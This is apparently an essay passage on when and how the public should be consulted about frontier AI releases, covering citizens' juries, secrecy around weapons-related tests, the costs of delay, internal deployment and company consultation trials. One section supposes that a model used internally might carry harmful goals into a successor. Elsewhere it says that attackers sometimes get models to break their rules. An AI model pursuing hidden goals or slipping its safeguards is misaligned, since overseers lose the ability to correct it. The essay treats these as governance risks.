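How convincing the two positions are depends on what evaluators are testing. Collins and Evans are right about the virology test that OpenAI used for Astra, in which someone has to judge whether a suggested fix for a failed experiment would work. A virologist can do this, and so perhaps can an experienced laboratory technician without a doctorate, whom Collins and Evans would welcome. A citizens' jury doesn't have the knowledge to do it, and its mistakes could be dangerous.

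A model that scored 25% would have beaten the average virologist without triggering a warning, because OpenAI set the warning line at 31%. Virologists can explain what a model at that level could do, but they have no special authority over how cautious OpenAI should be.

Suppose a company tests a companion feature, a chatbot voice that remembers users' problems, asks about them the next day and messages users who have been away. The company gives it to 1,000 people for three months and compares them with a similar group without it. On average the users feel less lonely, but 50 more of them than in the other group stop seeing their friends, and 800 say they would be upset to lose the feature. A marketing manager might read the last figure as satisfaction and a psychologist as dependence.

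The evaluators must decide in advance which of these outcomes would count as a failure, and that decision largely determines the result. Jasanoff and Wynne have the better argument here. It would help to hear from users, former users, parents and therapists, but most adults know something about friendship and loneliness, so the people with relevant experience don't form a clearly defined group.

A short trial may also miss effects on society. Fourie cites Griffin and Jacobs, who analysed just over 100 AI safety evaluations and made the preliminary finding that no single evaluation can reliably show a system's societal impact.

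Collins and Evans still have a point about the companion, because a vote cannot establish whether the feature caused 50 people to stop seeing their friends, or whether three months was long enough to find out. Both evaluations therefore combine political choices with technical work. In the biological one, the main political choices are about thresholds and acceptable losses, and people can discuss them separately from the laboratory details. In the companion trial, the evaluators must decide what a good life with such a product would look like before they can choose what to measure.

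### Why high stakes pull both ways

When the stakes are high, the public has a stronger claim to be heard, because people could die from a decision they had no say in. Mistakes, delays and leaks also do more harm.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the stakes does not settle the matter. Let S be the harm from a wrong decision. Suppose a consultation has a probability a of preventing that harm and a probability b of causing a harm of the same size, for instance because somebody leaks a dangerous method or because the discussion holds up an urgent repair. Running the consultation costs c. Then:

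net benefit = (a − b) × S − c

If a is 1%, b is 0.2% and c is $1 million, the results for different stakes are as follows:

| Harm from a wrong decision | Chance that consulting causes it | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.2% | A loss of $920,000 |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | A gain of $79 million |
| $10 billion | 2% | A loss of $101 million |

Higher stakes make the running costs almost irrelevant, but they also magnify whichever of a and b is larger. Organisers of a high-stakes consultation therefore have a strong reason to reduce b, for example by keeping dangerous details out of the discussion. The formula leaves out fairness, since somebody who might be harmed may have a right to be heard even if their contribution is unlikely to improve the decision.

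Urgency further complicates the order. In Funtowicz and Ravetz's example, cities have to plan for rising seas before scientists know how far they will rise, so waiting for all the facts would be imprudent. The National Academies suggest that agencies consider interim measures to reduce a risk during a long decision process. For a frontier model, a developer could give vetted defenders limited access during a consultation on wider access. This helps only if the limited access is safe enough, and evaluators would have to judge that before the public had been heard.

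### What secrecy prevents

Evaluators cannot publish everything they learn from a weapons-related test. An attacker could learn from the questions, the correct answers, or a description of how testers got around the safeguards. Even knowing that a model succeeded with one pathogen and failed with another might help an attacker choose between them. Governments may also classify results or methods, which would make it illegal for a developer to share them.

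They can usually publish a good deal about the test without these details. A summary could give the type of ability tested, the threshold, whether the model passed it, who ran the test and for how long, which tests the testers did not finish, where they disagreed, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. People could then discuss what should follow if the conclusion is correct, but they could not check the conclusion itself, because they cannot see whether the questions were too easy or the testers gave up too soon. A summary can also mislead by being selective, as the difference between OpenAI's announcement of Astra on September 1 and its fuller report two days later suggests.

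Members of the public with security clearance could fill some of this gap. They could read the evidence, question the testers and tell everyone else whether the summary was fair. They could also challenge the secrecy. The National Academies recommend asking whether confidentiality claims have closed a process to outsiders, and whether anyone reviews those claims. Such a review could separate details that would help an attacker from those that would only embarrass a company.

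But a cleared panel would be a poor substitute for an open discussion. Clearance checks tend to exclude people for reasons such as certain foreign ties or serious debts, so even a randomly selected panel would no longer resemble the population. Its members could not fully explain their reasons to outsiders, and they would depend on the experts who briefed them. A larger panel is also more likely to leak. If each member has a 1% chance of revealing something, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% for six members and 22% for 25.

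A closed panel would also miss knowledge that nobody thought to look for. Residents noticed the pattern of Lyme disease, for example, and no official could have known in advance to give them clearance.

Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that a straightforward technical problem can turn into a struggle over citizens' right to know when a company or agency owns information relevant to policy. Journalists, lawyers and pressure groups then join in checking the evidence. A developer that withholds more than it needs to may therefore face a longer dispute than if it had published.

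Secret evidence is also a reason to consult earlier. If a test result will be kept secret, people can still discuss beforehand what should follow from it. For example, they could discuss what a developer should have to do before releasing a model that makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed at producing a dangerous virus. The evaluators can later apply the answer without revealing how the model helped the novice. This works less well for an ability that nobody anticipated, because no rule would cover it.

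### Four decisions

The schemes, the dispute over expertise and the limits of secrecy suggest a different order for each of the following decisions.

| Decision | Main difficulty | Suggested order |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | There are too many to discuss one by one | The public helps set general rules, experts check each update, and the public reviews the rules periodically |
| Model near a weapons-related threshold | The harm could be severe and much of the evidence is secret | The public discusses the threshold, experts test the model, and a small cleared panel checks their conclusion |
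| Release of model weights | Nobody can undo it | Experts test, the public discusses the results, experts test again, and then somebody decides |
| Companion feature | People disagree about what counts as harm | The public and users help choose what to measure, experts run a trial, and people discuss the results before release |

A routine update might make a model faster or improve its arithmetic. Consulting the public on each one would waste people's time, and they would probably stop answering. Evaluation can come first for these updates because the public has already helped shape the rules. The rules should state when an update stops being routine, for instance if a quick test finds a new dangerous ability or if the update changes how the model responds to lonely users.

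An outside auditor could check that developers follow these rules. Suppose a developer wrongly labels 10 of its 100 updates as routine. An auditor who examines 20 of the 100 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one mislabelled update. Finding one would give the auditor grounds to examine the rest.

Public discussion of a model near a weapons-related threshold has to come early because most of the later evidence will be secret. It should cover the burden of proof as well as the threshold itself. Funtowicz and Ravetz note that societies treat pollution differently depending on whether they presume a process safe until proven dangerous or dangerous until proven safe. The same choice arises when a model crosses one warning line and falls just short of another. If the rule already requires evaluators to treat a mixed result as dangerous, the developer cannot choose the convenient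 interpretation afterwards.

Some consultation can still follow the tests. For example, Astra's biological safeguards block some harmless requests. Teachers and researchers could explain which of these requests matter most to their work without learning anything useful to an attacker, and the evaluators could then test whether the developer can safely allow them.

The case for the full alternating process is strongest for a release of model weights. Klinke and Renn's criteria for judging a risk include how widely the damage would spread, how long it would last and how hard it would be to reverse. They call a risk "Pandora's box" when it is uncertain and rates high on all three, and an open-weight release could fit that description well. Testers would also have to examine the model without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

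The developer can first offer the model only through its own servers, where the model can still be withdrawn. Suppose there is a 5% chance that releasing the weights would do harm of 300 units, and a 95% chance that it would bring a benefit of 10. Releasing them at once has an expected value of −5.5. If a trial on the developer's servers would reveal any danger with certainty, and the delay reduces the value by 1 unit, waiting has an expected value of 8.5. If the trial would miss half of the dangerous cases, the expected value of waiting falls to 1, which is still higher than that of immediate release.

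The people who gain from open weights may not be the people at risk, so a public discussion after the trial and before the release could change the values of 10 and 300, or lead people to reject the calculation. A small company that cannot afford a rival's service might put the benefit much higher, and a hospital that expects more cyberattacks might put the harm higher. Experts could then test the disputed points further before anyone published the weights.

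For the companion feature, consultation should come before the trial, because the evaluators need to know which outcomes people care about. The people consulted should include former users and people who would never use the feature, since satisfied customers are the easiest for a company to find. Secrecy is a much smaller problem here. The company may want to protect its methods and must protect participants' privacy, but it can publish the main results in full and let people discuss them before it decides whether to release the feature.

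A company can switch off a companion feature in a day, but doing so could hurt users who have become attached to it. The people who help plan the trial could therefore also discuss how the company should withdraw the feature if it turns out badly, for example by giving users several months' notice.

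## How long consultation takes, and what delay costs

Several of these sequences would keep a finished model off the market while the public discusses it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long the discussion takes, how long testers need the model anyway, and how soon a newer model would replace it.

### Consultations, tests and release cycles

The best figures on mini-publics come from Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who analysed 289 cases from 1986 to 2019 for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. On average, participants met for 3.7 full days spread over 6.6 weeks, but the length varied a lot with the type of process. In a deliberative poll, for example, people hear and discuss evidence for a day or two, then answer a survey.

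| Type of process | Average meeting days | Average time from first to last meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 18.8 | 47 weeks |
| Citizens' jury with breaks between meetings | 4.1 | 7 weeks |
| Citizens' jury on consecutive days | 3.4 | Less than a week |
| Deliberative poll | 1.6 | Less than a week |

Preparation often takes longer than the meetings. Among the 98 processes with data on this, 48% needed 12 weeks or more to plan the agenda and write the briefing materials, and 98% needed at least five weeks. Recruiting people by lot usually took three to eight weeks, though organisers can do this while they prepare. Most processes took six to seven months from beginning to end.

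An organiser in a hurry could perhaps prepare in five weeks and hold a jury on consecutive days, finishing in less than six weeks. Even this would have been too slow for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 27 days after its first public warning. It would also fall short of good practice for a citizens' assembly. *What does the standard say?*, guidance from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, asks for at least 30 hours of meetings with time between them for reflection. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that rushing the process leads to a hasty decision.

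The authority then needs time to respond. In 2014, 43 residents of Melbourne met six times over four months to advise on the city's ten-year financial plan. The council took another seven months to accept 10 of their 11 recommendations.

Outside testers of AI models work much faster, mainly because developers give them little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the access times that developers and testers have published. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025, while AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside organisations have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. Sometimes they get no access before launch, and *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model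 From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators with more time can design tests for a particular model, fix the ones that don't work and run them again. But the developer has to assign staff to help them and may have to delay its release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. If developers gave testers those four weeks, organisers could prepare a consultation in the same period.

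New models arrive faster than most mini-publics can report. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a capability index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any improvement as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant, so the real pace is somewhat slower.

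A model that loses first place is still useful, and many customers will stay with its developer, but individual developers also release new models quickly. Epoch AI's data show that Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.5 with versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 after intervals of about ten, ten and six weeks. A typical citizens' jury on Opus 4.5, commissioned on the day of the model's release, would have reported at about the time Opus 4.8 came out, or later.

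Consulting after release would avoid the wait, but people adopt AI products quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, an account of a speech by Chwalisz. She argued that if governance lags years behind deployment, norms will already have formed by default.

### When waiting is worth it

The earlier worked example can be extended to estimate the loss from delay. After a clean test result, the chance that the model would do harm was 10/865, or about 1.2%. Releasing the model brings a benefit B. Suppose officials think it 95% likely that the public considers the harm 50 times as large as B, and 5% likely that it considers the harm 500 times as large.

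If they release the model without asking, the expected value is:

B − (10/865) × (0.95 × 50B + 0.05 × 500B) ≈ 0.16B

If they ask first and the answer is 50B, they release the model, which is then worth about 0.42B. If the answer is 500B, they withhold it and get nothing. Before they know the answer, asking is therefore worth:

0.95 × 0.42B + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.40B

So learning the public's view adds about 0.24B, mostly by avoiding a release that would be a disaster by the public's own standards. But the officials lose some of the 0.40B while they wait. Assume that benefits and harms accrue evenly over a useful life of L months, and that this life ends on the same date however late the release is. A wait of t months then pays if:

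0.40B × (1 − t/L) > 0.16B

Waiting is worthwhile if the delay (t) is less than about 60% of the model's useful life (L). If the model would be useful for 12 months, the delay can be up to about 7 months, which is just long enough for a typical mini-public. If a newer model replaces it after 3 months, the limit is less than 2 months.

These figures are sensitive to the officials' initial guess and to how well the consultation works:

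| Assumption, for a 12-month useful life | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|
| Original example | About 7 months |
| The chance that the public says 500B is 1% instead of 5% | About 1.4 months |
| The chance that the public says 500B is 10% | Almost the whole 12 months |
| The consultation gets the public's view right only 80% of the time | About 5 months |

When the chance of 500B is 10%, the expected harm exceeds the benefit. Officials who could not consult the public would withhold the model anyway, so waiting to consult loses nothing by comparison. When the chance is 1%, officials are already so confident about the public's view that consulting rarely changes their decision.

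A quick, imperfect consultation can also be better than a slow, perfect one. In the example, a two-month consultation that is right 80% of the time is worth about 0.23B, while a perfect one that takes six and a half months is worth about 0.18B. This is a good argument for a deliberative poll over a citizens' assembly when a model will soon be out of date. But nobody knows how accurate either method is, and it isn't obvious how to measure that.

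The most doubtful assumption is that the public has one weighting and that consultation reveals it. Suppose instead that 95% of people say 50B and 5% say 500B. The average is 72.5B, and release stops being worthwhile at about 86B, so both the average and most people's own weightings favour release. If officials already knew about this split, nothing they learned from consultation would change their decision, but one person in 20 would face a risk they consider far too high. The calculation doesn't settle how much weight officials should give those people.

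The formula also assumes that officials follow the public's answer, that consultation requires nothing but time, and that delaying one model has no effect on others. If a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, the public gets much of the benefit and risk anyway, and the delay mainly reduces the revenue of the developer that waited. Harm may also be uneven over time. A model that finds security flaws may be most dangerous in its first weeks, before defenders have repaired their systems, so a short delay that lets them start early could be worth more than the formula implies.

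### Consulting before the model exists

Officials lose nothing to delay if they know the public's view before the model is ready. In the example, they would then get the full 0.40B, and they could do so for every model that the same answer covers. They can try to learn the public's view that early by consulting once on a whole class of releases.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a way to define the classes, although they designed it for deciding how much access outside evaluators should have. Their first class covers minor updates and models with low systemic risk, the second covers models with a significant jump in capability, and the third covers models with a step change. People could agree on rules for each class, and officials could apply them for a year or two.

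A model that didn't fit any class would still have to wait for a new consultation. No one seems to have measured how long a public consultation on a class of frontier models takes, so we don't know how much time consulting by class would save.

A standing panel can respond to models that nobody anticipated. Organisers recruit its members once and call them together when needed, which saves weeks of recruitment and probably some preparation, since members will already know how testing works. According to a guide by DemNext, an authority with a permanent assembly can also build up an independent secretariat that learns to run the process without commissioning an outside organisation.

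Standing panels exist, but the ongoing citizens' juries in the OECD data met for an average of only 11 days over two years. If a developer released a model every 11 weeks, as OpenAI did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, such a panel could spend little more than a day on each and would have no time for other developers' models. It would need to meet more often or concentrate on the most important releases. The OECD data also don't show how quickly a standing panel can answer a new question, which matters most here.

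Organisers could replace a few members at a time to keep them from growing too close to the experts who brief them. They could do this between releases, when no model is waiting.

### Consulting during tests, and releasing in stages

Organisers can also prepare a consultation while evaluators are testing. Suppose the tests take four weeks, preparation takes five and the jury meets for half a week. If preparation starts when the tests finish, the consultation delays the release by five and a half weeks. If preparation starts on the same day as the tests, the delay is a week and a half, and jurors still see the test results before they reach a conclusion.

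The drawback is that organisers have to start before they know whether the model needs a jury. Some of their work will be wasted, for instance when a developer scraps the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. They also have to write most of the briefing before the results are in, then add them in the last week, when mistakes are easy to make.

Developers already gather some outside opinions during testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. These partners could presumably say whether the model was useful to them, but they were not a sample of the public, and people who get early access to a product have little reason to ask for a delay.

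Another option is to let some people use the model while the public discusses wider access. OpenAI released Astra in stages, but quickly. The company said it was giving the model to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). A first stage of two months would have left time for a short consultation.

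Staged release can greatly reduce what is lost by waiting. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) suggests that a limited release loses most of the benefits of a public one. Suppose it keeps 20% of the benefit but, because the developer vets the users, only 5% of the expected harm. Over the model's whole life, it would then be worth about 0.16B, the same as releasing the model to everyone without consultation. Officials would therefore lose almost nothing by starting with a limited release and consulting the public before a wider one.

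But the 5% figure may be too optimistic. A vetted company can be hacked, or employ someone who misuses the model. The first stage can also be unfair to those left out, such as a small security firm whose larger competitor has access.

### What AI can speed up

Reading thousands of responses to an open consultation takes a long time. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to help analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. He thinks a city government could not have done this before, but does not report how much time the AI saved or how accurate the analysis was.

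Weinberg also criticises such tools because they tend to make people sound more united than they are and to lose unusual views. In his hypothetical example, 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put their comments under a vague heading such as "community impact" or leave them out. He also warns that processing 50,000 responses in two days may produce a tidy report with less careful thought.

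Reading a random sample of comments is a much simpler way to protect against some of this. When Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion received 13,075 submissions, the organisers gave members a random sample of 300 to read. A random sample of 300 from Weinberg's 10,000 comments would contain about six comments from the worried group, and the chance of missing the group would be about 0.2%. Organisers could use AI to sort all the comments and have people read a random sample as a check on the summary.

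Software can also replace some of the staff who run discussions. In a trial described in Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, more than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, answered a question about social care. Organisers then chose 41 of them by lot for three online sessions. Small groups spent part of each session without a facilitator, while the software prompted people who had not spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had opportunities to share their views in these discussions.

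Some groups sat in silence at first, though, and several people found the 10 to 15 minute discussions too long. A participant reported that two others hardly spoke, apparently because they were nervous. So the figures of 83% to 93% may partly measure whether people had a chance to speak rather than whether they spoke. The results suggest that organisers could run many more groups at once, but the trial did not measure whether this was faster than an ordinary citizens' jury.

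AI probably saves less time for a citizens' jury than for an open consultation, because a jury's slowest steps are recruitment, preparation and the breaks between meetings. AI could help draft a plain-language briefing, but people who disagree about the model under discussion would still need to check the draft. They should be especially careful if that model's developer also made the drafting tool.

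### The model inside the company

Delaying a public release doesn't stop a developer from using the model internally. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and had not released it to the public four months later. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives this as an example of an unnecessary delay, and recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows internal use and development.

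The argument is mainly about models that can do AI research. A developer uses such a model to build a more capable one, and if the first model has harmful goals, its successor may inherit them. By the time the public is consulted about releasing the successor, it may be too late to correct those goals. Meanwhile, only a small group has access to the new abilities, and everyone else bases their opinion of AI on older models. A long consultation could therefore leave the public less informed about AI in general, even if the jurors learn a lot about one model.

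The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also says that public release can speed up AI research at other companies, and that delaying public release might be a step towards delaying internal use. Its conclusions are tentative, but the objection affects the calculation. If half of the 1.2% risk comes from internal use and continues whatever the public decides, consultation can prevent only the other half. The longest worthwhile wait over a 12-month life then falls from about 7 months to about 1.7.

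One reply is that internal use needs its own rules. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, describe internal use as a key source of both benefits and risks from frontier AI. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that the scope of American and European rules in 2025 was ambiguous enough for some internal systems to escape them. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards for public releases and for risky internal uses.

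A rule could let the developer test the model and improve its safeguards during a consultation, but not use it to build a successor. OpenAI voluntarily paused some internal work on Astra in August, which was a milder restriction. If the rule were binding, someone outside the developer would have to check compliance.

Outside assessors have some experience of assessing AI companies from the inside, but not yet on terms that would make the assessments reliable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of several developers. After publishing it, METR stood by its conclusions but said that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. METR had also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main findings.

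If a rule barred the developer from using the model for research during the consultation, delay would hurt the developer more, which would be a reason for organisers to keep the consultation short. But the rule would probably also postpone the model's successor. The model would then stay useful for longer, unless a competitor overtook it, so the public would lose less of its value by waiting.

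## Public input into frontier AI: trials and proposals

AI companies can ask the public about their models without waiting for a law or a standing panel. Several have done so since 2022, usually with about 1,000 people at a time.

### Which risks to test for

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a trial with OpenAI that came close to putting consultation first. The organisers wanted to know which risks the US public would like evaluators to measure. They recruited 1,000 Americans to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants completed a sentence about what they most wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They chose between two possible endings at a time and could add their own.

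The organisers had written 92 of the 136 endings with possible tests in mind, such as whether a language model pretends to be human. Participants wrote the other 44, including the five most popular. The top ending, which won roughly two-thirds of its comparisons, expressed a worry about people relying too much on something they don't understand. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies create evaluations for overreliance. Evaluators could check, for instance, whether users accept a model's false answers or stop looking elsewhere for information. Developers' safety policies focus mostly on weapons, hacking and automated AI research, so the public added a concern outside that focus.

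Many of the other popular answers were less useful to evaluators. Participants cared more about whether somebody would oversee AI than about any particular harm, though the format may have exaggerated this, because a broad statement has an advantage when people choose between two. The wish that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people" came fourth. Hardly anyone would disagree with it, but a tester would still have to decide what counts as hurting people. Two statements about timing ranked lower: a call for a plan to understand the harms of new AI tools after release came 22nd, and the view that companies should assess models after release as well as before came 33rd.

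The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. They had set their criteria in advance, and the rule makes sense for a project about designing tests, but it made the ranking lopsided. Participants clearly disliked the idea of getting rid of regulations, which came last, but the ranking doesn't show how many would have preferred to stop AI development.

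Six participants, whom the organisers picked from the first to volunteer, then met OpenAI at a roundtable. One compared chatbots to GPS, which she thought had stopped people from learning their way around, and said she could see herself becoming dependent. OpenAI had agreed to attend and to consider and respond to the report, but not to build any of the tests or to hold back a model until somebody had built them.

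### Rules for a model's behaviour

Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let the public write a "constitution", a list of principles that a developer uses to train a model's behaviour. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report collecting principles from about 1,000 Americans through Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The model they trained on this constitution was less biased than the comparison model on nine social dimensions and performed tasks equally well. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes the participants as representative of Americans.

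This trial came earlier in a model's development than the others, because people chose the principles before training. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes it as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. It is some evidence, but comparing two constitutions can't show that public authorship made the difference, because another group of employees might also have written a less biased one.

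Anthropic does not seem to have made this its usual method. Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote the constitution the company published for Claude in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic has used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. The interviews took only a week, but they did not include people who avoid Claude because they distrust AI.

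In 2023, OpenAI's first programme of this kind chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and funded them to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

In 2025 OpenAI consulted people about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains the method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, looked at prompts on subjects where reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, which the participants did not read, and OpenAI compared the two rankings.

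People agreed with the AI's ranking about 80% of the time, though random guessing would score 50% if the figure counts pairs of responses. The AI had also learned from human preference data in training, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may sometimes have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

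A researcher and an automated system each turned these disagreements into proposed changes. Only the researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others as impractical or wrong in principle. The company says it is less likely to change rules that take priority over others, so participants had the least influence over the most fundamental rules.

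The reviewers had a fair reason not to follow participants automatically. Someone judging a single political message may see no harm in it, even though a model that writes millions of them could manipulate an election. But participants never heard this argument, which might have changed some of their minds. OpenAI also did not ask them whether its final changes matched what they meant. In a follow-up, OpenAI notes that people could write their own criteria for a good response but did not see each other's, so the study can't show which criteria many people shared.

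### Forums with discussion

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has given people more opportunity to hear arguments. In 2022 it worked with Meta on a forum about bullying in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 participants from 32 countries. Two later forums, in 2023 and 2024, covered generative AI, including what chatbots should tell users and how long companies should keep data. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) gives a combined total of 1,500 participants for the two AI forums, whereas Landemore says each had more than 1,000.

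The lab recruits a representative sample in each country and gives participants briefing materials. They talk in small groups and question experts and policymakers. Siu, the lab's associate director, says participants were repeatedly open to many uses of AI chatbots as long as people were properly informed about them. This finding is useful for designing a chatbot but of little help in deciding whether a company should release a model like GPT-6 Astra, because informing users about the model does not protect the people those users might attack.

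In September 2025 the lab was preparing a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Sharing the forum should make it harder for any one company to control the questions, though they all presumably hope to sell or use agents. Siu expects the forum to show companies what users want and to support common standards in the long run. She also argues that voluntary experiments are not enough.

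### Influence on releases

None of these trials seems to have affected a decision about whether to release a frontier model.

| Trial | When the public took part | Who decided what to do with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk priorities, 2023 | Before anyone designed the proposed tests | OpenAI, which had promised to respond |
| Public constitution, 2023 | Before training | Anthropic, which trained a model on the result |
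| Model Spec, 2025 | Between two versions of the rules | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Chatbot forums, 2023 and 2024 | While companies were already offering chatbots | Meta |

The trials could still affect releases indirectly. If OpenAI had built a test for overreliance, a bad result might delay a model. But the accounts of these trials do not describe anyone showing participants an unreleased model's test results and asking whether to release it. So there is no direct evidence on how well ordinary people would answer that question, or how a company would treat their answer.

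Companies have nevertheless answered questions that they could have put to the public. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He may be right, but how many bad things to accept, and for which benefits, is a value judgement on which people might disagree with him. OpenAI's two trials asked people about risks to address and how a chatbot should reply, but not about this trade-off.

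DemNext describes public deliberation inside the laboratories as "promising, but constrained". One constraint is that the company chooses the subject and can ignore the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about deliberation by randomly chosen citizens have inspired laboratories to fund work on AI and democracy, and argues for a broader research agenda that includes whether AI will make democracies less stable.

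The newest arrangement between companies relies on experts. Austin writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency oversees it, and that the new authority has no such overseer.

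### Proposals and the order each sets

Most of the proposals for going further would give the public a more definite role. They differ in who goes first.

| Proposal | Order |
|---|---|
| US council on model constitutions | A federal testing centre vets the candidates, citizens choose three, and the centre monitors the models |
| Global assembly on the pace of AI | Citizens set the pace, and independent evaluators check that companies keep to it |
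| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Scientists report, then governments meet; campaigners want to add citizens' assemblies |
| Ban on superintelligence | Scientists must agree that it is safe and the public must support it, in either order, before anyone builds it |
| Assembly on values and acceptable risk | Citizens set limits, experts and officials act within them, and citizens review what they did |

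### A council to choose constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) has the most detailed plan for alternating between experts and citizens. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would analyse proposed constitutions for AI models and make sure none lacked key parts or posed undue risks. A representative council of 100 randomly selected citizens would then choose three. Members would serve for two years, after three months of briefing on how AI works. CAISI would evaluate how models trained on each constitution behaved, and could convene the council if new AI abilities made a constitution inadequate. Federal contracts could require companies to use one of the three.

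This avoids delaying every release. At OpenAI's recent pace of one model every 11 weeks, a single council decision would cover about nine models.

The strongest objection is that the council would control very little of its own agenda. It could choose constitutions but not write them. Laboratories, research organisations and universities could submit candidate constitutions, while members of the public would need 100,000 signatures to do so. Experts in government and industry would prepare the training materials. If the main laboratories all submitted documents that gave their models the same freedom to persuade people about politics, the council might have no real alternative to choose. Later councils' power to amend the constitutions partly answers this objection. Letting members reject all the candidates and say why would be another partial answer.

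CAISI's first step also involves a value judgement, because somebody has to decide which risks are "undue" before the council meets. The council could discuss that standard first, and CAISI could then apply it.

*Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) argues that regulating the contents of these documents also faces a legal obstacle, the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Frazier's council partly avoids this because a company could refuse its constitutions and give up the contracts. However, he expects few companies to turn down such lucrative business and thinks many private customers would want the same standard. Accepting the constitutions would look less voluntary as this pressure became more effective.

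Even if the council worked, it would not settle how much risk to accept. A constitution describes how a model should behave, but attackers can sometimes get a model to break those rules. Someone would still have to decide whether the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

Frazier also mentions that Facebook once gave its users a real vote on some of its policies, but the effort failed because of low turnout. A council of 100 avoids this problem because its members are there to take part, but it would miss some small groups. A random council would have about a 37% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

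### A global assembly

Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023) for choosing citizens by lot. They wanted deliberations in as many countries as possible, followed by a global citizens' assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) gives reasons to look beyond existing institutions: AI is changing quickly, countries are competing, and companies can move to places with weaker rules.

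By August 2026 Landemore doubted there was enough time for the original plan. She proposed starting with a consultation through ChatGPT and other widely used AI products. It would cover what people want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and the models would draft a set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would follow, and a global assembly could accept, amend or replace the result. The result would not be legally binding, but she hopes ignoring it would damage governments' reputations, as with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

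Landemore takes seriously the worry that AI companies would run the first stage and their products would summarise the answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with people in 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* argues that models cannot represent humanity's interests on their own, partly because of the limits of their training data.

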